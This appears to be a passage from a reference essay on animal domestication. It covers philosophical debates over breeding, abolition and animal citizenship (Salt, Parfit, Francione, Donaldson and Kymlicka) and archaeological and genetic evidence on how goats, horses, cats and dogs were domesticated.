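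Henry Salt, a vegetarian campaigner, spent nearly thirty years attacking this argument. He called it the "Logic of the Larder", the title of a piece in *The Humanities of Diet* (Salt, 1914), and philosophers still use the name. In an 1896 review, *Mr Leslie Stephen as Moralist*, Salt pointed out that on the same grounds a father could claim the right to kill and eat his children, and that the argument would equally justify slavery. Sir Herbert Maxwell had used it in an 1883 parliamentary debate to defend shooting captive pigeons, saying that a blue rock, a kind of pigeon, would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that the House had to consider the bird once it existed, not before.

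Later that year, in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (Salt, 1896), Salt imagined the pig answering that nobody had consulted it about being born and that it had never agreed to be butchered in exchange for life. He took the argument further in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (Salt, 1923), where he argued that people can call an animal happy or unhappy only if it exists. They therefore have nothing to compare its life with, and cannot claim that bringing it into the world did it a favour. He quoted the Roman poet Lucretius, who had asked what harm there could be in never having been born.

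The comparison with children is Salt's best argument. It works even if life is a great gift, because giving someone life does not entitle the giver to end it at six months. His claim about non-existence is easier to dispute. Many people are glad to be alive, and a philosopher can say that their lives are good for them without saying that they were worse off before conception. The claim also weakens Salt's own position. If no animal can be better off for existing, none can be worse off for it either, which makes it harder to explain what is wrong with breeding an animal that will suffer.

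### One litter of bulldogs

Suppose a breeder is choosing a mate for her female bulldog. If she picks a prize-winning male with a very flat face, the five puppies will struggle to breathe. If she picks a male with a longer muzzle, his five puppies will breathe easily. She chooses the prize-winner. One of the puppies, Otis, overheats on warm days and cannot run far, but he enjoys his food and his people, and on the whole his life is worth living.

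It seems obvious that the breeder has harmed Otis. But if harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the breeder has not harmed him, because he would otherwise not have been born. The other male would have fathered different puppies, from different sperm, rather than an Otis with a longer nose. Even if the breeder had waited for the next season and used the same prize-winner, the litter would have been five different dogs. Otis's brothers and sisters would not have been born either, so the breeder appears to have done something wrong without wronging any of the puppies. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and Clare Palmer applied it to pedigree dogs in *Does Breeding a Bulldog Harm It?* (2012).

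Palmer considers several explanations of what the breeder did wrong. One is that the breeder harmed others, such as a mother who needs surgery to give birth. Another is that different puppies could have made up "this year's litter", and the breeder produced ones that were worse off than those would have been. A third is that struggling for breath is a harm in itself, whatever the alternative. One can also argue that the breeder made the world worse than it could have been, even if she wronged nobody, or that breeding for a fashionable face at the expense of breathing shows a bad attitude to animals.

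On several of these answers, the breeder did wrong only because she could have bred healthier puppies. That is a reason to choose the male with the longer muzzle, but an abolitionist needs a reason not to breed either litter. Counting bad breathing as a harm in itself better explains how breeding Otis could be wrong, but it gives no reason against breeding the healthy puppies.

The non-identity problem also does little to justify harm that people do to an animal once it exists. Dorf on Law's *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem* (2018) separates this from harm that is built into the animal's existence. If Otis's owner refuses to pay for an operation that would help Otis breathe, Otis is worse off than the same dog would have been with the operation. A pig on its way to slaughter also already exists, and if it were not killed, the same pig would go on living. The problem therefore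 offers some defense of breeding animals, but hardly any of killing them.

For the healthy litter, abolitionists have to say that creating an animal can be wrong even if it has a good life and no reason to regret being born. Francione imagines a laboratory that could produce people who would always be dependent, had no families, and served as companions or did jobs around the house. They would owe their existence to the laboratory, and they might be happy. Francione expects most of us to reject the project absolutely, and he is probably right. The comparison shows that "they would not otherwise exist" is not a complete defence, but not that breeding dogs is equally bad, because much of the horror may come from using humans, who could understand what they were made for.

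### Objections to ending domestication

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who would keep domesticated animals as members of society, object in *Zoopolis* (2011) to treating dependence as degrading. They point out that many disabled people rely on others every day without losing their dignity. Francione replies that nobody breeds people to be dependent. He adds that societies spend a great deal on helping disabled people become as independent as they wish, without valuing them any less, and that dependent humans keep basic rights that can be enforced if a carer abuses them. This is a fair answer to the charge of contempt for disabled people, but a weaker defence of his claim that a dog's relationship with people "can never be 'natural' or 'normal'". Dogs have lived with humans for more than 15,000 years, and it is hard to see what other life would be normal for a pug.

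Donaldson and Kymlicka also point out that the remedy for slavery was to make the freed people equal citizens, not to stop them from having children. Francione answers that slavery was a legal status imposed on people who could live autonomously once it was abolished. Abolishing the ownership of dogs would leave them just as dependent, because breeding has changed the animals themselves. He gives a similar answer to those who say that wolves consented to domestication by staying near human camps. A wolf that came for scraps could leave again, and it did not agree to its descendants being bred into dogs such as pugs.

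Some supporters of animal rights reject Francione's conclusion. In *Animal rights, domestic animals, and self-domestication*, Jeppsson (2025) supports animal rights but not getting rid of all domestic animals. According to The Point's *Using Animals*, Salt wrote in 1892 that the animals people use have a special claim on their courtesy. He thought that using animals creates duties toward them, whereas Francione wants to abolish that use.

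A more practical objection is that ending a domesticated species means controlling the reproduction of every member, which is one of the things abolitionists object to. Francione replies that animals have no right to reproduce. He argues that if dogs had one, so would billions of cows, pigs and chickens, and a vegan world would be overrun with them. Healey and Pepper leave the method of transition for later work, but point out that anyone who keeps pets has to control their breeding too.

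That reply shows that both sides have the problem, but it does not solve it for Healey and Pepper. On their account, only a dog's own interests can justify power over it. Neutering may protect a female from some diseases, but the purpose of neutering every dog would be to prevent future dogs, which does not benefit the dog being neutered. They could reasonably say that this is a last use of a power that would otherwise continue for ever, but that justifies the operation by its effects on others.

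Domesticated lines would be much harder to end in some species than in others. Farmers control the breeding of dairy cows and broilers so closely that they could end those lines mainly by no longer breeding them and keeping males and females apart. Dogs would be far harder. If there are at least 700 million of them and about four in five live outside direct human control, abolitionists would have to catch and neuter more than 500 million animals that choose their own mates.

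Stephen supplies an answer to the worry that extinction would be cruel in itself. In the same 1893 essay, he wrote that "a corporation may be suppressed without injury to its members", and imagined boys wiping out a bird species by taking its eggs, without any adult bird suffering. The last domestic cows could likewise live out comfortable lives. They might miss having calves, but that would be a loss to those cows, not to the species.

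## The view that domesticated animals should be kept as members of society

Donaldson and Kymlicka, two Canadian political theorists, agree with Francione that domestication wronged the animals and that nobody should kill them or treat them purely as resources. But they disagree with him about the remedy, arguing in *Zoopolis* that humans should make domesticated animals citizens of the societies they already live in.

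### Citizens, residents and separate nations

Kymlicka thinks theories of animal rights leave too much unanswered because they usually ask only what humans owe to any creature that can feel. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, he compares animals to passengers getting off a plane. Nobody may kill or torture any of the passengers, but their rights to stay, work and vote depend on whether they are citizens, tourists, foreign students or asylum seekers. Likewise, a wolf and a dog have the same basic rights, but humans owe the dog more because they made dogs dependent on them.

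*Zoopolis* therefore assigns further rights according to how animals live with humans. Domesticated animals would be citizens. Wild animals would have sovereignty over their territory, so people could not clear a forest just because no human owned it. Squirrels, crows and other wild animals that live in towns would be "denizens", a status like that of a foreign resident. They could stay, and people would have to avoid harming them, but nobody would have to feed them or raise their young. Donaldson and Kymlicka's second book on the subject, *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025), keeps this scheme but drops the word "sovereignty". Donaldson explains in Meijer's interview *Doing Politics with Animals* that some readers had taken the word as a defence of the present nation state.

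In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) argue that domesticated animals should be citizens because humans brought them into society as a caste to serve them. They say justice requires the same remedy as for freed slaves, which is full membership. Kymlicka calls domestication wrong both in its motive, which was to make animals more useful, and in its methods, which were confinement and control of mating. This describes modern breeding better than it describes the domestication of wolves, which were attracted by people's rubbish. But farmers still confine animals and control their mating, so the argument doesn't depend on how domestication began.

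Kymlicka and Donaldson add that domestication makes citizenship possible. Citizens have to live close together, communicate and trust one another, which people can do with dogs and cattle but not with spitting cobras or blue whales. The same traits make animals easy to exploit, which is largely why breeders selected for them.

### Dependent agency

A cow cannot vote or follow a debate. Donaldson and Kymlicka respond with the idea of "dependent agency", which the philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers developed for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Such people may be unable to describe the life they want, but someone who knows them well can learn much about it from their gestures, sounds and expressions, and help them pursue it.

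For an animal, this means that a person who knows it offers it real alternatives and watches what it does. The person acts on the most likely interpretation of its behaviour, then tries something else if the animal does not seem content. Such people would also speak for the animals when, say, a council planned a road across their pasture.

Kymlicka and Donaldson illustrate the idea with Bill and Lou, two oxen that ploughed fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. In 2012 Lou injured his leg, and Bill would not work in a yoke with another ox. Kymlicka and Donaldson interpret this as a wish to retire with Lou. That is plausible, though Bill may just have disliked the new ox. Someone practising dependent agency could have found out more by offering Bill other partners and lighter work, and by leaving the gate open to see where he spent his time.

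The college decided to kill both oxen and serve them as hamburgers. A sanctuary offered them a free home, but the college refused, partly because they would go on eating and emitting greenhouse gases without doing any work. It also argued that the move would be so stressful that they would be better off dead. The college had described the oxen as members of its community and said that it listened to their interests, but calling them members did little to protect them from people who had other plans for them.

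### A flock of sheep as citizens

Suppose a village takes over a flock of sheep. Earlier breeders gave the sheep deep skin folds to increase their wool, and the folds damage their health. As citizens, the sheep would have a right to stay for life, so the villagers could not sell them for slaughter when they grew old. The villagers could open up rougher land nearby, where sheep could choose to spend less time with people. Kymlicka and Donaldson call this "partial exit" and guess that most horses would move away from humans and that many dogs would want more human company.

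Mating is a harder problem. Some abolitionists would sterilise the flock, and a conventional breeder would pair particular sheep to get rid of the folds. In the GBS Schweiz interview, Kymlicka rejects both as coercive. He would let people influence which possible mates the sheep meet, so the villagers could bring in rams with smoother skin and let the ewes choose among them. This still gives people a lot of power over the bodies of later generations, though they would be using it for the lambs' health and without restraining any ewe. Kymlicka would allow gene therapy only if it also improved the life of the treated sheep.

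The villagers would also have to limit births. The 20 ewes in a flock of 40 might have 30 lambs in one year. If sheep live for about ten years and nobody kills them, the flock can add only four lambs a year without growing, or two per ewe over her lifetime. *Zoopolis* argues that animals have a right to mate and raise young, but not in ways that place unfair burdens on others, and it allows people to use birth control after an animal has had a family. A ewe could therefore have one or two lambs and then receive a contraceptive.

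These sheep need shearing for their own comfort, and *Zoopolis* accepts that people may use the wool. The sheep could also work by grazing around solar panels. The test for work is whether the animal enjoys it and how much coercion the training takes. Kymlicka approves of a hound tracking a lost child, because hounds like following scents, but not of show jumping, because trainers usually have to "break" the horse. He suspects that the life of a guide dog may be closer to slavery than most people want to believe. He sees no acceptable form of commercial dairy farming, because it relies on keeping cows pregnant and taking away their calves. But he can imagine people using a little surplus milk or a few eggs from animals they keep as companions.

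Citizenship would also give the sheep public health care, rescue from fires and floods, and retirement. A small British party, Animals Count, proposed a national health service for companion animals in its 2010 election manifesto. In return, the sheep would have duties, such as learning not to butt children, much as dogs learn not to bite. Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, objects that animals are innocent in a way that citizens are not, because nobody can hold them responsible for what they do. Donaldson and Kymlicka can answer that two-year-olds are citizens, although they too are still learning not to bite and cannot be held responsible for what they do.

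### Palmer, Cochrane and Korsgaard

One can accept strong duties to domesticated animals without treating them as citizens. Palmer (2011), in *Animal Ethics in Context*, argues that people who create dependent and vulnerable animals acquire special duties to care for them. On this view, villagers must rescue their sheep from a flood, but they have no duty to rescue wild deer unless humans helped to put the deer in danger.

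This explains why people must look after a dependent animal, but it doesn't settle whether they should have created it. *Palmer, Ch 7*, a set of course notes on her book, presents the test case of a pig engineered to be perfectly happy in a crate, with no wish for company and little wish to move. The pig doesn't suffer, and because of the non-identity problem it is hard to say that its makers harmed it. Palmer looks for the fault in the people who would make such a creature, and in the arrogance of wanting a feeling being so completely in their power. She finds this explanation more persuasive than the claim that the pig's life is bad for it, but still open to serious doubt.

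Cochrane doubts that such power in itself wrongs most animals, though Healey and Pepper reject his view of animals' interest in control. He separates liberty into freedom from interference, control over one's own life, and freedom from domination. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) imagines a woman whose owner has raised her from childhood to want only to serve him. She is content and gets what she wants, yet most people think she would be better off free. He explains that she could form, revise and pursue her own idea of a good life, but slavery prevents her. He argues that most animals cannot do this, so freedom is good for them only when it leads to something else, such as less pain or more enjoyment. According to Global Policy's review of his later book, he makes exceptions for great apes and cetaceans.

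If Cochrane is right, keeping a contented sheep behind a fence does not wrong it. But his argument also applies to some humans. A person with a severe cognitive disability may never be able to revise a plan of life, and on his account would also have no interest in liberty for its own sake. Cochrane accepts that others may sometimes have to decide for such people, but few would accept that anyone could own them, however kindly, and he would need another reason to rule out ownership. Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, argues that freedom should be an important goal even if it is only instrumentally valuable to animals. For example, keepers often misjudge what an animal would enjoy, and an animal with several options can correct some of their mistakes.

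The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard builds on Immanuel Kant's ethics but rejects his view that humans have duties only to rational beings. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues that people make claims on one another because things can be good or bad for them, and that things can be good or bad for other animals too. She concludes that animals are ends in themselves, even though they cannot make moral laws. In an earlier essay, *Interacting with Animals* (2011), she proposed that humans should treat animals only in ways the animals would plausibly consent to if they could. She thought that killing animals for food would fail this test, but that keeping them as companions might pass, and perhaps also taking their wool, milk or eggs, if they lived well and in something like their own way.

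These views would allow different kinds of farming. Cochrane would let a farmer own sheep, fence them in, choose their mates and sell their wool, as long as the sheep did not suffer and nobody killed them. Donaldson and Kymlicka would forbid owning the sheep or choosing their mates. Korsgaard might allow a humane dairy that sold its milk, which Kymlicka thinks is impossible in practice. Only Palmer leaves room for slaughter. She holds that even painless killing needs some justification, but that the harm depends on how much good the animal would have had and how closely its mind connects its present with its future.

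Donaldson and Kymlicka treat health care as a right of citizens, so a sick domesticated sheep has a claim to treatment that a sick wild fox lacks. Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, objects that rights based on membership tend to neglect outsiders whose needs are just as great.

### Cats

Birth limits that might work for sheep would fail for cats. Palmer (2013) points out in *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?* that cats have about four kittens in a litter. If every female had one litter before going on birth control, and half the kittens were female, the number of females would double in each generation. Canadians kept about 8.5 million cats when Palmer wrote, so they would soon need homes for 17 million, and then for 34 million.

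Routine neutering would prevent this, but *Zoopolis* objects to denying an animal any chance to mate and have a family. Palmer considers whether neutering could be justified as good for the cat itself, and concludes that the health benefits are too uncertain to justify neutering every cat. Neutering lowers the risk of some tumours and makes males fight and roam less, but it also makes obesity more likely, and with it diabetes. Keeping cats indoors would restrict their movement, and letting them out would allow them to kill birds and mice that people are supposed to protect. Putting bells on cats cut predation by nearly half in one small study, and in another it reduced the number of mammals they caught but not the number of birds.

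Donaldson and Kymlicka call cats a "unique challenge" and ask, without answering, whether people would be justified in bringing about their extinction. A theory of membership can admit exceptions, but cats are one of the most popular pets in the world, and the theory comes close to abolitionism in their case.

### Who can object, and farm sanctuaries

An animal with dependent agency has a say only if someone chooses to listen. Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, notes that women, the propertyless and other excluded groups fought for their own inclusion, whereas animals can resist particular treatment but cannot demand membership in society. He replies that young children and severely disabled people also depend on others to win and defend their rights, and that most people accept them as full members of society.

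The comparison shows that animals could be members, but it makes their position look safer than it would be. Most children grow up and can then complain about how adults treated them. The people who speak for a disabled relative do not usually profit from the relative's labour, but the people who know a working ox best often profit from its labour. A society could reduce abuse by letting only people with nothing to gain from the animals speak for them. This would not end domination in the political sense, because humans would still appoint those people and could overrule them.

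Donaldson and Kymlicka's 2025 book gives animals a larger political role than *Zoopolis* did. In an essay on the book in *Political Animals*, they describe a troop of olive baboons whose dominant males died of tuberculosis. The survivors became more tolerant and taught young males who joined the troop to behave the same way, and the new customs lasted after the original survivors had died. This is good evidence that animals can change how they live together without discussing it. But the males who had dominated the baboons were gone, while domesticated animals would still be living with humans.

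Farm sanctuaries come closer to testing this view. In some of them, Donaldson and Kymlicka write, people give rescued animals a large and varied place to live, introduce them to one another gradually, and track where they go and whom they seek out. They then make changes in response, such as digging a bigger pond or putting up more shelters. Cows, pigs, emus and turkeys work out how to share the space and greet newcomers. Nobody there profits from the animals, so people lack the motive that made the way Green Mountain College interpreted its oxen so suspect.

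These descriptions come from sympathetic observers, cover few animals and lack a comparison group. They make it credible that farm animals can influence the details of their surroundings when people pay attention. They provide much less evidence about mating, because sanctuaries generally prevent breeding so they have room for other rescued animals.

Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts that people and animals can run a sanctuary together as equals. He doubts that a country could work this way, because national politics requires knowledge and skills that people can learn but animals cannot. National laws would also decide what rights the sanctuary's residents had. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that face-to-face politics cannot replace government on a larger scale. Animals would therefore help make decisions within the sanctuary, such as those about its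 pond, but only humans would decide whether the sanctuary should exist.

Present numbers make the difficulty worse. If all of the roughly 30 billion chickens, pigs, sheep, goats and cattle became citizens tomorrow, humans would make up only about a fifth of the population. Donaldson and Kymlicka expect the numbers to fall greatly, because farmers would stop breeding animals they could no longer kill or sell. A few people would still want the company of cows or hens. For broiler chickens, the result would be close to what Francione wants, except that small flocks would remain. The two views differ far more over dogs, since millions of people would still want to live with dogs even if they could not own them.

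## Did animals come to humans, or were they captured?

Budiansky's bargain is most plausible if the first animals came to people voluntarily, and Kymlicka's comparison with slavery is most plausible if people took them by force. In *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012), the American archaeologist Melinda Zeder describes a similar division among specialists. Some think people deliberately gained mastery over animals, and others describe a partnership that benefited both. A few, among whom Zeder counts Budiansky, think animals manipulated unwitting people. Zeder herself thinks different species took different routes to domestication.

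### Three pathways

Zeder calls these routes the commensal, prey and directed pathways. Larson and Fuller apply them to 32 species in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (2014).

On the commensal pathway, wild animals first approach people to eat their food waste or the mice attracted by their stored grain. An animal that flees when a person is fifty metres away gets less food than one that waits until the person is ten metres away. If boldness is partly inherited and the bold animals mostly breed with one another, the group around the camp gets tamer over the generations. People at first only tolerate the animals, then find uses for them, and later confine them and choose which ones breed.

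Dogs are the standard example of animals that came to humans. Cats followed mice into the grain stores of early farmers, pigeons moved from cliffs into towns, and guinea pigs in the Andes ate kitchen scraps. Chickens probably came to humans too. Pigs are harder to place because they eat human waste but people also hunted them. In western Asia, their bodies changed so slowly that domestication may have taken 3,000 years.

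Animals that come to live near humans can start to change without anyone selecting them. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* followed wild mice that lived in a Swiss barn and were used to people. Within a few years, more of them had white patches, and their heads had become shorter.

On the prey pathway, people act first, but their aim is to secure their supply of meat. Sheep, goats and cattle were wary of humans and had no interest in their rubbish. As people settled down, they overhunted nearby animals. Bones from Sha'ar Hagolan, in Israel, suggest that people there severely overhunted cattle and pigs before domesticating them. Hunters could respond by sparing breeding females, later by controlling where the herd went, and eventually by controlling which males bred. At each stage docile animals were easier to keep, so the herd became tamer.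 Llamas, alpacas, water buffalo and reindeer followed the same route, though the people who domesticated reindeer were nomadic hunters.

The directed pathway is the only one in which people set out to domesticate a species. They already had cattle or sheep, so they could imagine a domestic version of another wild animal. Horses, donkeys and camels had sometimes been prey, but people brought them under control mainly for transport. Most species domesticated in the past few centuries also followed this pathway. The world's pet hamsters, for example, descend from one brother and sister taken from the Syrian Desert in 1930.

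Domestication often combined the three pathways. Brown rats lived off human settlements long before people captured some and bred them on purpose. *The origins of the domesticate brown rat (Rattus norvegicus)* points out that even the commensal pathway ordinarily ends with people intervening directly.

### The goats of Ganj Dareh

Archaeologists cannot tell directly from a goat bone whether the goat was wild. They used to look for smaller bodies and differently shaped horns, but these changes can appear long after people take control of the animals. In *Domestication Processes and Morphological Change*, Marshall and Weissbrod (2011) argue from the history of the donkey that a definition of domestication based on such changes can miss early herding. Archaeologists therefore also study which animals people killed and look for traces of pens, dung and milking.

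The best-studied case is Ganj Dareh, a village occupied from about 8200 to 7600 BCE in the Zagros Mountains of western Iran. According to *Stable isotope analysis of human bone from Ganj Dareh, Iran*, the first evidence that humans controlled goats comes from this site, where the archaeologist Brian Hesse noticed that many of the animals were young males.

Hunters who want the most meat from each kill go for large adult males. Herders have a reason to kill males earlier. Fifty female goats will have about as many kids with three males as with fifty, so a herder can eat nearly all the males once they have grown without reducing births. Herders in the region today kill most males between about 18 months and two years of age and keep females until they are past their best breeding years.

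*Herded and hunted goat genomes from the dawn of domestication* (Daly, Mattiangeli and colleagues, 2021) compared Ganj Dareh with Asiab, a site in the same region that people had abandoned more than a thousand years earlier.

| | Asiab | Ganj Dareh |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9750–9300 BCE | 8200–7600 BCE |
| Goats that lived past four years | nearly 70% | about 20% |
| Females for every male | 0.67 | 1.11 to 1.86 |

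At Ganj Dareh, people killed 60% to 70% of male goats before the age of two and a half, while a similar proportion of females lived past that age. People seem to have herded goats there and hunted them at Asiab.

The kill pattern alone would not be conclusive. The soft bones of young males decay faster than those of adult females, which inflates the count of females. Hunters can also spare females without keeping a herd, as gazelle hunters in the Near East did, and nobody domesticated gazelles. But the sheep at Ganj Dareh make both explanations less likely. Decay or a general habit of sparing females should have produced the same pattern in the sheep, whose bones lay in the same ground as the goats'. Instead, most of the sheep bones came from animals in their prime, which suggests that people were still hunting them.

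Other finds suggest herding. The village contained many bones of newborn and unborn kids or lambs, so pregnant females probably lived in or near it. Animals had left hoofprints in mud bricks before the bricks dried. At Sheikh-e Abad and Jani, two other sites in the region, archaeologists found signs that people penned animals and burned dung.

Daly and colleagues also sequenced DNA from 15 goats, ten from Ganj Dareh and five from a nearby site. Thirteen belonged to a population closely related to later domestic goats, and the other two were probably wild goats that hunters had killed. Some goats inherited long identical stretches of DNA from both parents, a sign that relatives were mating. Yet the herd was genetically diverse, so it probably did not descend from just a few captives.

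These goats still had the large bodies and scimitar-shaped horns of wild goats. Horns began to change after about 7500 BCE at Ali Kosh, a lowland village outside the range of wild goats. Bodies became smaller around 7000 BCE, perhaps partly because of the climate. So for centuries before the goats looked any different, people had been deciding which ones lived long enough to breed.

*Early animal farming and zoonotic disease dynamics* reports that people had taken goats to Cyprus by 8400 BCE. These goats also looked wild, but they can only have crossed the sea by boat, so they are even less likely to have wandered into human company. For goats, the evidence fits growing human control much better than the idea that they approached people voluntarily.

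### Chickens, cats and horses

The later date for chickens, described at the start of this reference, has also changed the likely explanation of their domestication. *The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens* (Peters et al., 2022) compared the spread of rice and millet farming with the first appearance of chickens within the range of the red junglefowl, and concluded that stored and growing grain drew the birds out of the trees and towards people. This is plausible, but the match in dates does not rule out capture, because farmers who moved into junglefowl country would also have had more opportunities to collect eggs and chicks.

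De Martino and colleagues (2025), in *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe around 2000 years ago*, analysed 87 ancient and modern genomes and found that domestic cats reached Europe only about 2,000 years ago, most likely from North Africa. Wildcats were on Cyprus by about 11,000 years ago, and archaeologists had thought it likely that early farmers took cats on to Europe. Given the later date, the cats around the first grain stores may have contributed little to today's pets.

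In China, a different species lived around people for thousands of years without becoming domestic. Han and colleagues (2025), in *Leopard cats occupied human settlements in China for 3,500 years before the arrival of domestic cats*, identified the small cats at early farming sites as leopard cats, a wild Asian species. Larson and Fuller had earlier listed China as a second place where cats followed the commensal pathway. The leopard cats probably came for the rodents, but they eventually disappeared from the settlements, and traders later brought domestic cats from the west.

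The evidence of control is much clearer in horses. Librado and colleagues (2024), in *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 BCE in Eurasia*, studied 475 ancient genomes and found that the ancestors of modern domestic horses spread rapidly across the continent from about 4,200 years ago. At the same time, close relatives began to mate and the interval between generations shortened, both signs that people were choosing mates and breeding horses young. More than a thousand years earlier, people at Botai, in Kazakhstan, had kept a different line of horses, whose generations had also shortened. The line that spread grew in number because people controlled its breeding, so its numbers are poor evidence that horses had come to people willingly.

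### Dogs

Specialists still disagree about whether people or wolves began the process that led to dogs. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton suggested that people captured wolf pups and raised them in camp, since many hunter-gatherers keep young wild animals as pets. But hand-rearing tames a wolf without changing what its pups inherit. For wolves to become dogs this way, the tame ones would have had to stay in camp as adults and breed mostly with one another, and people would have had to favour the gentler pups for many generations.

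People did keep wolves at some point. *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island in prehistoric Scandinavia* (Girdland-Flink et al., 2025) describes two wolves that lived between 3,000 and 5,000 years ago on Stora Karlsö, a Swedish island with no native land mammals. People almost certainly brought wolves there by boat. The two wolves had no detectable dog ancestry and ate seafood, as the people there did. This makes Galton's first step more believable, but the wolves lived long after dogs had appeared, and as far as anyone knows they did not lead to a new kind of dog.

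The rival theory is that wolves came to human camps to scavenge. One difficulty is that ice-age hunters moved around, so they left no permanent rubbish heaps. Larson and Fuller suggest that some wolves followed the hunters, as some North American wolves follow migrating caribou. The wolves that follow caribou spend part of the year in the same places as forest wolves and sometimes mate with them, but the two groups still differ genetically and in colour. Wolves that followed people could have diverged from other wolves in the same way, without a fence to separate them.

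Moran (2026), in *We tend to think wolves became dogs because humans tamed them*, describes a 2025 modelling study in which less fearful wolves fed near human camps and bred with others like themselves until they split into two populations. A model like this can show only that the process was possible, not that it happened.

The ancient DNA published in 2026 is more informative about what happened afterwards. Marsh and colleagues found that the early dogs in Türkiye and England were genetically much more alike than the people they lived with, which suggests that different groups of people exchanged dogs. At Pınarbaşı, in Türkiye, people buried puppies in the same area as their own dead. At Gough's Cave, in England, someone pierced a dog's jawbone after it died, and people there also modified human bones.

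Bone chemistry gives some idea of what these dogs ate. Heavy nitrogen becomes more concentrated at each step up a food chain, and aquatic food chains tend to be long. The puppies at Pınarbaşı had high levels of it, which suggests that their mothers ate fish. People there probably caught small fish in nets, so the dogs may have lived on handouts or scraps. But this evidence cannot distinguish a kept animal from a wild one. At Gough's Cave, for example, a wolf had much the same diet as the dogs and the people.

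*Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* finds that all dogs have ancestry from wolves related to those of eastern Eurasia, and some also have ancestry from a western population. The western ancestry could come from a second domestication or from later mating with wild wolves. Larson and Fuller call such mating "introgressive capture" and warn that geneticists have often mistaken it for a separate domestication. Marsh and colleagues think later mating more likely explains the western ancestry in dogs, but neither team could establish how many times domestication happened.

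The dog from Switzerland already had about a third less genetic diversity than wolves of the late ice age. This suggests that dogs descend from a small founding population, which could equally have been a few litters of captured pups or a small group of wolves that followed a camp. The oldest dogs that geneticists can identify had already separated from wolves and were living closely with people. Researchers would need earlier remains, from when wolves were becoming dogs, to decide between the theories, and they might not recognise such an animal. How the wolf became tame was still an open question in November 2026, according to Tierwelt's *Hunde in der Steinzeit*.

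### What an animal can choose

A wolf that fed beside a camp, left and came back the next night made a choice in the ordinary sense, because it could have hunted instead. Its return is some evidence that it preferred scraps to whatever else it could get. A goat that stays behind a fence gives no such evidence, because it cannot leave. But the wolf's preference does not show that the scraps were good for it. Wild ducks land beside a hunter's decoys because they like the company of other ducks, which puts them within the hunter's range.

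Saying that the species chose is harder to defend than saying that individual wolves did, because for a species "chose" is only shorthand for bold wolves leaving more descendants around camps than shy ones. The same process can occur in animals that nobody imagines making agreements. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes damselfish that protect tiny shrimps around the algae they tend. The shrimps do better near the fish, and their waste fertilises the algae.

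As Francione says, a wolf that came for scraps did not agree to have its descendants bred into pugs. It could not have known that this would happen, and even if it had, it would have had no right to accept on their behalf. Similarly, a woman who takes a job that comes with a cottage does not commit her great-grandchildren to work for the employer, much less to let him choose whom they marry.

Defenders of the bargain could say that each generation renews it by staying. The philosopher David Hume answered a similar argument about governments in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*. He compared a poor subject who stays in his country to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he would drown if he left. A pug is in a worse position than Hume's passenger, because human breeding has also made it less able to survive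 without people.

Most of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and a village dog that scavenges from several households can still walk away from any of them. If such dogs stay near people when they have other ways to feed themselves, that is better evidence of acceptance than anything a wolf did 16,000 years ago. But it is evidence only that they accept the life they now lead, not that they accept being neutered or shut in a flat.

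Capture does not prove that domestication is wrong either. Someone who penned a wild goat 10,000 years ago may have wronged that goat, but any wrong to a goat alive today comes from what its keeper does now.

How a species came under human control is a poor guide to how its descendants live. Chickens probably came to people for grain, but most chickens raised for meat now live in crowded sheds. People brought goats under control by hunting and herding them, yet many goats still spend their days on open hillsides and raise their own kids.

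## Did animals have to be useful to be kept?

People have caught and reared far more kinds of wild animals than they have domesticated. In the 1860s Francis Galton collected travellers' accounts of young moose that followed a canoe along the bank, bear cubs that women suckled, and a chief's pet lion. He argued in *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals* (1865) that almost every species had had many chances to be domesticated, and that those still wild must lack something domestication requires. A later version, *Domestication of Animals*, lists six conditions. The animal must be hardy, have an inborn liking for humans, love comfort, be useful, breed freely and be easy to tend.

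Galton used "love of comfort" to mean a dislike of the constant alarms of wild life. He estimated that an antelope in South Africa ran for its life every day or two. He thought an animal that enjoyed this excitement would never come back once it got loose, while one that didn't might return even to people who beat it.

Galton illustrated usefulness with the story of a seal that a Shetland fisherman had caught young. It was affectionate, visited his hut and caught its own fish. As it grew, it pushed the children about and snapped at strangers, so the fisherman dropped it in a stormy sea far from home. It returned within a day or two, and soon afterwards a visiting sportsman shot it, not knowing it was tame. Galton thought that if the seal had been useful "and not troublesome", the fisherman would have caught others and might have produced a domestic breed. The story doesn't show whether the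 seal's lack of usefulness or the trouble it caused mattered more.

### Diamond's fourteen species

The American geographer Jared Diamond took up Galton's question in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), in a chapter titled *Zebras, Unhappy Marriages, and the Anna Karenina Principle*. He counted 148 species of wild land mammals that weigh more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) and eat mostly plants or a mixed diet. People had domesticated only 14 of them before the twentieth century. Thirteen came from Eurasia, which Diamond defines to include North Africa, and one came from South America. None came from sub-Saharan Africa, which had 51 of the 148 species.

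Diamond argues that any one of six obstacles is enough to keep a species from being domesticated. The first is diet. An animal turns roughly a tenth of its food into body weight, so it takes about 10,000 pounds of maize to raise a 1,000-pound cow. A meat-eater of the same weight would need 10,000 pounds of livestock, which would have eaten 100,000 pounds of maize. This makes lions impractical to raise for meat. Elephants eat plants but grow too slowly, because a rancher would wait about 15 years for a calf to reach full size. People who want a working elephant find it cheaper to catch one.

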